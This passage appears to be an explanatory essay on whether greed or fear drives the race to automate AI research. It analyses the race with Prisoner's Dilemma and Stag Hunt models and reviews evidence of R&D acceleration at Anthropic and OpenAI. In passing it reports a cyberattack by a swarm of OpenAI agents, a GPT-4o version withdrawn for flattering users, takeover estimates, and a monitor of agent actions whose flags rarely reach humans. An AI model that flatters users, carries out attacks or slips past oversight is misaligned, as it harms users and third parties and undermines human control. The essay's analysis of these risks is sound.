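# Greed and fear in the race to automate AI research

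## What a greedy and a fearful race would look like

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, are racing to automate AI research by building AI agents that can do the work of AI researchers. An agent is a program that carries out long tasks by itself. These agents would write code, run experiments and decide which experiments to run next, producing the next generation of AI models. The American and Chinese governments have a stake in who wins, and each can speed its companies up or hold them back.

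People in the race already go fast partly because of what they hope to gain and partly because of what they fear. We don't know which motive will determine their speed once agents do most of the research. If it is fear, we also don't know whether companies and governments will be more afraid of each other or of the technology.

### Who is racing, and for what

Companies that build the most capable general models are called frontier labs. Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, names four American companies at the top: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; and Elon Musk's xAI. Meta is trying to become a frontier lab too. The Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Xiaomi. An estimate in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them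 six to seven months behind, or 13 to 14 months if they could no longer learn from new American models. They are also much smaller. According to Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025.

Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and its defence department buys from the labs. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite that recommendation as part of an American story that a race is already under way. They doubt that the story fits China, which in their judgement does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence,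 meaning AI far more capable than any human.

Companies and states want somewhat different things. Companies can sell AI that replaces paid labour, and employers will pay thousands of dollars a year for it, according to the essay Keep the Future Human. States talk about economic and scientific leadership, but the essay alleges that behind closed doors, military and intelligence officials worry more about getting AGI first than about avoiding its risks.

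Labs want to automate AI research first because doing so might help them win everything else they compete for. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, recounts that the mathematician Jack Good coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" 61 years ago for a machine that improves itself in a runaway cycle, now called recursive self-improvement. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), who interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, describe the idea as a positive feedback loop. If a lab's agents halve the time it takes to produce a better model, that model makes better agents, which shorten the next round too. A lab that entered this loop a few months early might see its lead grow, whereas leads have so far tended to shrink as other labs copied the leader.

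In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that forthcoming models could do it, according to Common Dreams in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In China, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, predicted at a state-backed technology forum in March that no trend in the field would matter more in the coming year than "self-evolution", Chow writes. People in the field still dispute how strong the loop is and how far it has progressed.

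If automating AI research greatly speeds up AI progress, it affects every motive in the race at once. Being first becomes more valuable, coming second becomes worse, and fewer people review each step before the next model is built.

### Gain, and two kinds of fear

Call development *greedy* when its pace depends mainly on the gain that a company or state expects from having the technology, or from having it first. Call it *fearful* when the pace depends mainly on fear. The labels are descriptive, and AI researchers have no settled vocabulary for the distinction. "Fearful" also covers two things that pull in opposite directions:

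- *Fear of rivals* is fear of what follows if a competitor gets there first. It pushes towards speed.
- *Fear of the technology* is fear of accidents, misuse or loss of control, whoever builds it. It pushes towards caution, that is, giving up speed or capability to lower risk.

Older fields have partly drawn this distinction. In *Rational Theory of International Politics*, Charles Glaser separates states that compete because they feel insecure from states that compete out of "greed", by which he means a wish to expand their territory. That sense of greed fits a software company only loosely, but the practical advice applies better. In *Fear Factor* (2024), Glaser writes that the standard answer to a greedy state is to deter it, while threats against an insecure state can backfire by making it more insecure. Economists found a similar pair in patent races. *Strategic R&D Policy* (Beath, Katsoulacos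 and Ulph, 1989) showed that the outcome depends on two forces, "the profit incentive and the competitive threat".

In a made-up example, a firm earns 10 a year. With a new invention it would earn 15, but if its rival got the invention first it would earn 2. The greedy reason to race is the 5 a year it could gain, and the fearful reason is the 8 a year it could lose. If the invention added nothing to the winner's earnings, the greedy reason would disappear, but the firm would still lose 8 a year if its rival won. A race can therefore continue even when no firm in it expects to gain.

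That sum leaves out fear of the technology, because that fear does not depend on who wins. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. His estimate concerns how people build AI, regardless of which country builds it.

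One way to tell the motives apart is to ask what would change a developer's behavior. A developer driven by fear of rivals would ease off if it had no competitors. Proof that the systems are safe wouldn't affect that developer, but it would let a developer that fears the technology speed up. A greedy developer would respond to a fall in expected revenue.

Real people can have more than one of these motives at once. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that stopping is therefore infeasible. In the same passage he calls for slowing down enough to get through a "treacherous stretch" safely. We would need to find out which fear he acts on when the two conflict.

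### Why more fear may not bring more caution

A frightened industry might not slow down. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, drew the lesson from the Manhattan Project that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Axios quoted the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

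The belief that AI will be very powerful supports both the fear that it will escape human control and the fear that its owner will dominate everyone else, so people who hold one fear will usually have reason to hold the other. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the assumptions behind the case for racing. Much of that case depends on the assumption that advanced AI would give a "decisive strategic advantage", which an authoritarian state could use for lasting world domination. Without that assumption, they point out, losing the race is much less horrifying. A warning shot, an alarming event short of catastrophe, could therefore lead people either to slow down or to race harder. A cyberattack by runaway agents is evidence both of the danger from those agents and of what a rival could do with agents that obeyed.

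Katzke and Futerman (2025) start from the racers' own premises, that AI would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, but reach the opposite policy. They argue that, on those premises, a race raises the risk of great-power war, of losing control of the AI systems and of damage to liberal democracy at home. Each side would then do better to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, which they call a trust dilemma. They disagree with the racers less about how dangerous AI is than about whether the two powers can assure each other that they will hold back. Katja Grace (2026) argues more bluntly in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor.

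Fear of rivals also tends to persist even when they are behind. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States could slow down comfortably once it was further ahead. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models had kept trailing in evaluations over the previous year, yet people still talked about China "catching up". They cited facts about electricity or engineering graduates that, in her view, have little bearing on the frontier. If she is right, a bigger lead will not by itself make anyone more cautious.

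Even sincere fear of the technology may not slow anybody down. *Pacing the Frontier* says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A lab may also reason that if somebody is going to build dangerous technology, it should be somebody careful. Amodei rejects that reading of his "race to the top", the idea that a responsible company can get others to meet its standards, but he concedes in Part 2 that the method works better for the company in the lead and that being ahead accelerates the field.

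For these reasons, what a company or government delays, limits or spends is a better measure of its caution than the number of worried statements it makes.

### Signs of each motive

The pursuit of gain shows first in early releases. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Miles Brundage noted that outside testers were getting between a few days and a few weeks with new models. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. Some of the change could be because labs had got better at testing. Brundage replied that better testing should catch more known faults before release, but that companies kept releasing models with faults. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

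Early release alone can't distinguish greed from fear, because a company afraid of its rivals would release early too. Spending helps to tell them apart. In a greedy race, spending follows revenue, or investors' belief in future revenue, and falls when that belief does. Spending that continues after nobody expects it to be profitable looks more like fear of rivals. By this test, the prospect of gain was strong in 2026. Martin describes Anthropic and OpenAI preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and Outlook India reported in *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* that xAI had raised $20 billion. However, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety concerns would delay his company's offering, which counts against greed.

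Lobbying is another sign to watch. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused the labs of asking for restraint in public while paying people to prevent it, citing OpenAI's efforts against mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts. Personal gain motivates individuals too. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site, retells an exchange with a senior employee of an AI start-up who put the chance that AI would end life as we know it at 50%. He said he stayed because he got a nice house and car in the meantime.

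Secrecy is another sign of fear of rivals, and it comes easily in this field. Kreps observes that nobody can count AI progress from a satellite, as they can missiles, because it sits in datasets, private code and computing clusters. Rivals who can't see each other's progress will tend to assume the worst. But secrecy can have other causes, since companies keep ordinary trade secrets and a lab worried about misuse will lock up its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Secrecy about accidents is a more telling sign, whether it comes from a lab or a state.

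A second sign is state control, in which a government takes over research, directs it, or punishes a company for holding back. Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that when Anthropic resisted on safety grounds in early 2026, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and that OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours. Sabotage would be the most extreme sign. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Kreps and colleagues volume, warns that a state might attack a rival's AGI project because it believed the rival was close to a disarming capability, even if no such capability could exist.

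The clearest sign of a greedy and fearful race is an official or executive who admits that the technology could cause a catastrophe, then cites a competitor as the reason to keep moving fast. Bessent's remark cites a competitor but doesn't admit the danger.

Labs that fear the technology should be willing to make sacrifices for safety. A lab that pauses loses sales and perhaps its lead. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to a post by Amodei that Freedom Bunker reprinted in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He called the delay very substantial in a field where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Labs that support a rule binding every competitor at once give up some of their own freedom to act. Sharing safety findings embarrasses a lab and gives its competitors useful knowledge.

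These signs can also mislead. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, whose objection Freedom Bunker also carried, argued that rules written for labs with large legal teams would help those labs keep out new competitors. A company that wants a common rule for profit will look a lot like one that wants it out of fear. It helps to ask whether the rule would constrain the company proposing it, and whether that company keeps to the limit while its competitors do not.

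### Four answers

Greed may continue to drive the race. Martin comes closest to this view. He argues that even if the labs sincerely want to slow down, the market's likely reaction gives them a strong incentive not to. He also thinks each lab is waiting for assurances from the others, so his account includes some fear of rivals.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected fear of rivals to dominate the race. In a 2024 passage that the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and disputes, he wrote that governments that recognize the danger of AI will also recognize that months of delay could leave them permanently behind. He thought any arms control agreement would then be extremely unstable, because each side would fear that the other was about to break it and pull ahead.

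Fear of the technology may take over instead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urges this more than he predicts it. He became convinced that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, because AI was getting better at building its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out a cyberattack that summer. He wants outside evaluators inside every lab, then limits agreed among democracies, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

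Another possibility is that automation may arrive gradually and the present mixture of motives continue. The political scientist James Fearon represents this view, although he wrote about war rather than laboratories. Rendall and colleagues cite him among the sceptics who point out that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production. He also argues, in the Kreps and colleagues volume, that AGI would leave nuclear powers as vulnerable to each other as before, which would make coming second much less frightening.

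## How far AI research has been automated

By the autumn of 2026, AI agents were writing most of Anthropic's code. In OpenAI's research organization, agents worked about three hours for every hour a person worked. People still chose what to work on. An outside review found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had until late 2025. That estimate has a wide margin of error, and nobody has yet shown that the speed-up can sustain itself.

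### The feedback loop

To improve a model, researchers think of a change, write the code to test it, run the experiment on a cluster of chips and study the result. They put the changes that work into the next large training run. Agents can take over some of these steps. If agents do those steps faster than people can, the next model arrives sooner, and so do the better agents built on it.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) divides the skills needed for AI research into two kinds. Software engineering covers writing the code and running the experiments. "Research taste" is the ability to judge which experiments are worth trying, and an agent without it would spend a lot of expensive computing time on bad ideas. Agents seem to be improving at both, but the evidence is clearer for engineering.

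Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, gives a simple mathematical version of the loop. Let C be the research ability of an automated researcher, and suppose that it grows in proportion to its current level:

dC/dt = kC

The solution, C(t) = C₀eᵏᵗ, is exponential growth. If ability doubles in the first year, it is four times as high after two years and eight times as high after three. Human researchers don't become smarter or faster each time they finish a model.

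However, AI progress already looked exponential before agents did much of the research. Lermen cites estimates that the labs' computing power doubles every seven months, and that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months. Together these trends double "effective compute" about every 3.7 months, since 1/7 + 1/8 is roughly 1/3.7. Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development would therefore be a doubling time that shortens after agents take over more of the work, not exponential growth alone.

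Even then, the loop might fade out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 10% improvement in agents raises research output by 6%, which makes the next agents 3% better. The following round adds only 0.9%, and the effect soon dies away. If each round added more than the one before, progress would keep accelerating without any further push. From a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough for that, though they appear to be strengthening.

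Several things could keep the loop weak. Experiments take time, and a faster agent can't make a two-week training run finish in a day. It could run more experiments at once, but only if the lab has enough chips. Lermen's equation assumes that automated researchers overcome slow experiments, limited data, limited hardware and the tendency of good ideas to get harder to find.

Human work can also become the bottleneck. At Anthropic, Claude produced so much code that people couldn't review it fast enough, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If writing code takes half of a project's time and agents make it instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before. Speeding it up further would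 require automating the other half.

### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's shared codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors added eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, estimated the effect on research. Every model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. But he assumed that each line of code was as valuable as before and that code had not become wordier. He also noted that colleagues at METR disagreed with him, and that his mathematics had been checked by Claude but not by a second person.

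Anthropic has since published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which sorts research tasks on a scale devised by the research organization Epoch AI. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the levels run from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3 the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

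The jump is large, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model could overcount the tasks that agents lead, and the error might change as the company moves to newer models. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast the work improves models. If agents lead a quarter of the tasks but people still do the slowest ones, the lab may not speed up by much.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It supported the announcement with records of how its staff use agents:

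- By mid-August, agents put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June they had put in less than one.
- The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices that OpenAI charges customers, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.
- The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025.

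These figures mostly measure effort. Agents that run all night on a failing experiment would raise the first two. OpenAI acknowledges that its computing power also grew, which could explain some of the extra experiments. The company also calls anyone in its research organization a "researcher", including people who manage projects.

A more useful measure is how often agents succeed. OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge the outcomes of tasks its researchers had set, excluding those with uncertain results. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

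Tests of open-ended research have given conflicting results. Fist and colleagues report that Anthropic's models worked on an unsolved problem in AI safety for five to seven days and improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. The results may differ because Anthropic's agents had a numerical score to improve, while Kirgis's agents had to satisfy experts. Two papers are too few to be conclusive, but their rejection is consistent with OpenAI's finding that agents still do little of the planning.

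### Whether progress has sped up

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people into the company for just over eleven weeks. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

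METR measured Anthropic's progress using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

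METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the speed-up, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October, perhaps 80%, but calls that figure substantially uncertain. It also thought that other factors had probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025.

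Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI, which is close to METR's finding. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, and METR's margin of error is much wider than the gap between that and a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

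METR's evidence from staff estimates is weaker than the rest. In interviews and informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because METR's own research showed that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions, and the same objection applies to these estimates. If each person did 12 times as much useful research and nothing else held the lab back, it would be hard to explain why its models were improving only twice as fast.

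The speed-up is also smaller, at 1.4 times the earlier rate, when METR includes models from every developer. One explanation is that the scores of Anthropic's older models were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other developers do. Fist and colleagues report that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent testing showed no recent acceleration.

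METR's other well-known measure, the time horizon, doesn't resolve the disagreement. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete half of the time. METR estimated one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but did not consider its figures robust.

Faster progress on tests may also overstate how much AI systems have improved overall. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow from broad capabilities because AI systems could get better at optimizing research benchmarks without improving at other valuable work. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to optimize for. Even so, a narrow gain could matter in the race if it covers the tasks needed to build the next model.

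The evidence therefore supports a real but uncertain acceleration at one company, with people still in charge of the work. The dispute is mostly about what comes next. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, takes this as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. That goes well beyond what a year of data from one lab can establish, and thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR's finding is also hard to reconcile with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, unless the loops have strengthened since then or will strengthen in the future.

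### How a speed-up would change a lead

Suppose two labs are three months apart and both work at ordinary speed. The leader then automates its research and works four times as fast. Three months later the follower reaches the same level of automation and speeds up too. The table shows each lab's position in months of ordinary progress.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 0 | 3 |
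| After 3 months | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| After 6 months | 27 | 15 | 12 |

In the first three months, the leader makes 12 months of ordinary progress and the follower makes three, so the gap grows from three months of ordinary progress to 12. It then stays at 12 because both labs work at the same speed. The follower now makes 12 months of ordinary progress in three, so it is again three calendar months behind. After six months, it has made 15 months of ordinary progress, which puts it where the leader was three months earlier.

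The example assumes that the follower automates at the same point in its progress as the leader did, and gets the same benefit. It also assumes that the leader stays at four times normal speed. If better agents make the leader faster still, the capability gap widens again, though the follower stays three calendar months behind as long as it repeats the leader's path. If the follower can copy the leader's methods or learn from its models, the gap shrinks. A follower that never speeds up, perhaps because it can't get enough chips, falls behind by another three months of ordinary progress every month.

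The two ways of measuring the gap matter for different decisions. A rival that fears attack cares about the capability gap, because the leader might be able to do things in those three months that the rival can't defend against. But a leader that wants to use its lead for safety work has to measure that lead in calendar time. Its capabilities may look a year ahead, but if it pauses for three months while the follower works at full speed, it loses the whole lead. Automation could therefore make the follower more afraid without giving the leader more time for safety work.

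METR found no speedup close to fourfold. If research moved at twice its ordinary speed, a three-month lead would amount to six months of ordinary progress. If Chinese labs are about six months behind, as ChinaTalk estimated, and everyone eventually works at four times the old speed, that gap would amount to two years of ordinary progress.

### Why outsiders can't see the pace

Anyone who pays for a new model can test it, including a competitor or a foreign government. They have much less to examine when a lab's research process speeds up, because the best models may stay inside the lab for months. The Indian Express reports that the systems behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, and that the company completed three of them between July and October. According to thezvi, someone looking only at the public models could still claim that progress had not sped up, apart from a jump at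 Mythos. That may be why Epoch AI's testing showed no acceleration in August.

Outsiders with access can't always pass on what they learn. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The first reason is about protecting a gain and the second is about the danger of a faster race, but both lead to the same redactions, so a reader can't tell which mattered more.

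For now, outsiders depend on what each company chooses to disclose, but the labs have proposed some remedies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

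Even the people running a lab may lose track of the details of their agents' work. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents could write about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, roughly 10,000 times what a thousand full-time researchers could read. Raj reports that in August, Anthropic already had around 30,000 agents working at any given time on its main internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out. The monitoring system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a human.

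Governments have to decide how frightened to be with less information than the labs have. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that automated AI research could be a source of "major strategic surprise", though experts at the workshop disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was. A government that watches only public releases could miss a rival's acceleration until the rival uses the results. It could also mistakenly believe that a rival is accelerating and race to keep up.

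## Greed and fear in a two-player race

Suppose two governments must each choose between racing to automate AI research and pausing, without seeing the other's choice. The best choice for one may depend on what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices like this, lets us quantify the gain from racing and the fear of not racing separately, and work out how each changes as the technology looks more dangerous.

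### Two games

By convention, four letters stand for what a player gets:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Player pauses | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| Player races | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

In a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, T is the highest payoff, followed by R, P and S. Each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had paused. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) traces the game to two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately, and each gains by betraying the other.

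In a *Stag Hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or either can catch a rabbit alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* gives each hunter a payoff of 3 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both chase rabbits. If only one hunts the stag, he gets 0 and the other gets 2. A hunter should go for the stag if he trusts his partner to do the same, and for a rabbit if he doesn't. When both hunt the stag or both chase rabbits, the outcome is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither hunter could do better by changing his choice alone.

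Greed is T − R, what a player gains by racing when the rival pauses. Fear is P − S, the loss a player avoids by racing when the rival races. The psychologist Clyde Coombs made a similar split in the 1970s to explain why people defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where greed and fear are both positive. In the Stag Hunt above, greed is 2 − 3 = −1 and fear is 1 − 0 = 1, so a hunter chases a rabbit only because he doesn't trust his partner.

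"Fear" here means fear of rivals. A player's fear of the technology is counted in the payoffs, because it lowers the value the player places on every outcome in which somebody races.

### Adding a risk of catastrophe

Many people who think a pause is impossible see the AI race as a Prisoner's Dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a version of this argument from Hunter Ash, who says he is about as far from an AI safety advocate as possible. He argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built AGI that worked. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

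The essay, whose author teaches philosophy, tests this with a small model. Winning the race with AI that stays under control is worth W. Losing to such an AI costs the same amount, so it is worth −W. If the winner loses control of its AI, both sides get D, a large negative number, and this happens with probability p. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If both pause, nothing changes and both get 0. The payoffs are therefore:

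- R = 0
- T = (1 − p)W + pD
- S = −(1 − p)W + pD
- P = pD

P has no W in it because the even chances of winning and losing cancel out.

The essay doesn't divide these payoffs into greed and fear. That division is an addition to it, as are the worked figures here and in the examples that follow. Subtracting gives:

- greed = T − R = (1 − p)W + pD
- fear = P − S = (1 − p)W

Greed falls to zero at p = W/(W + |D|), where |D| is the size of the catastrophe. The essay finds that the race changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt at the same point. Fear stays positive until p reaches 100%, because a country whose rival is racing already faces the risk of catastrophe, and pausing would only lose it the chance of winning.

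Suppose W = 1 and D = −9, so catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The last column shows the minimum probability a player must assign to the rival pausing for pausing to be the better choice.

| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Greed | Fear | Rival must be this likely to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.95 | Never enough |
| 10% | 0 | 0.90 | 100% |
| 15% | −0.50 | 0.85 | 63% |
| 30% | −2.00 | 0.70 | 26% |
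| 50% | −4.00 | 0.50 | 11% |

To get the last column, let q be the chance that the rival pauses. Racing then beats pausing by an average of q × greed + (1 − q) × fear. At p = 15%, that is −0.50q + 0.85(1 − q), which is zero when q is about 63%.

Below 10%, greed and fear of the rival both favour racing. Above 10%, only fear of the rival does, and a player who trusted the rival would stop. So on these assumptions, as the players grow more afraid of the technology, they first lose the greedy motive for racing, but fear of each other can keep them racing. Whether they stop depends on how much they trust each other, and the more dangerous the technology looks, the less trust they need.

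Ash's 50% threshold is right if catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good. The essay considers it conservative to assume that catastrophe is nine times as bad (D = −9), which would lower the threshold to 10%. It also finds 99 times as bad plausible, which would lower the threshold to 1%. It notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, which is at or above the threshold when D is −9.

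However, the people who decide might not weigh the outcomes like this. A commenter on the essay pointed out that, for an individual, building superintelligence quickly could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. A leader who thought that way would put W much closer to |D|. Automating AI research could also bring W closer to |D|, by making victory more complete. If winning were worth 3 instead of 1, and losing −3, the threshold would rise from 10% to 25%. At a 15% chance of catastrophe, greed would rise from −0.50 to 1.20. News that AI research is speeding up could therefore make people more afraid of the technology and still increase greed in the race.

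### Changing the assumptions

The two players might disagree about the danger. If one country puts the risk at 5% and the other at 30%, the first will race whatever the other does. The second would pause if its rival did, but it can see that its rival won't, so it races too.

Mistaken beliefs about the other side do the same damage. Two countries might both put the risk at 15% while each believes the other puts it at 5%. Each then expects the other to race, races in response, and takes the other's racing as confirmation of its belief.

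A player may also think its rival is more careless. Suppose a lab believes that its own AI would escape control 15% of the time and its rival's 30% of the time. Its greed stays at −0.50, but its fear rises from 0.85 to 1.45, because losing the race now also means a higher risk of catastrophe. To pause, it would have to be 74% sure that the rival would pause too, up from 63%. A lab that sincerely worries about AI can therefore conclude that it should build AI first, because its fear of the technology strengthens its fear of the rival.

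Unequal chances of winning leave the threshold at 10% but change how much trust each side needs. If the leader would win 80% of the time when both race, then at p = 15% its fear is 1.36 and the follower's is 0.34. To pause, the leader must be 73% sure that its rival will pause too, while the follower need only be 40% sure. The leader has more to fear because it gives up more by letting its rival race alone. The model exaggerates this, since it assumes that a player who pauses while the other races always loses. A leader that is a year ahead could pause for a month and still be in front. At risks below about 6%, the leader has a different reason to refuse an agreement, which is that it would rather have both sides race than both pause. Game theorists call this a Deadlock.

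The threshold again stays the same if losing is less bad than winning is good. Making losing half as bad lowers the trust needed at p = 15% from 63% to 56%, and making it twice as bad raises it to 72%. Ash's fear of losing therefore can't turn a Stag Hunt back into a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it does make cooperation in the Stag Hunt harder to achieve.

This case also exposes a weakness in the definition of fear. If losing did the player no harm, P − S would still be about 0.43 at a 15% risk. All of it would come from the player's even chance of winning, which most people would call greed. In the original example, where losing is as bad as winning is good, half of the "fear" comes from this chance of winning. The split between greed and fear works well for predicting when trust could stop a race, but it describes what players feel less accurately.

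The essay's most important assumption is that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, because the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any that come later. In a reply to a comment, its author concedes that if a loser's AI could also cause disaster, pausing might be the only equilibrium at higher levels of risk. Suppose that each racer's AI has the same independent chance, p, of going wrong and that either failure would be catastrophic. At p = 15%, the risk when both race is then about 28%. Fear falls from 0.85 to −0.30, so a country would do better to pause even if it knew that its rival was racing. With these numbers, the same is true for any p above about 11%.

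The case for pausing alone depends heavily on how much danger the second racer adds. If a failure of the loser's AI were catastrophic only half of the time, the threshold for pausing alone would be 22%. If it were catastrophic one time in ten, no level of risk would make pausing alone the better choice. People who say "they'll build it anyway" usually assume that the second racer adds little danger.

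### RAND's version of the race

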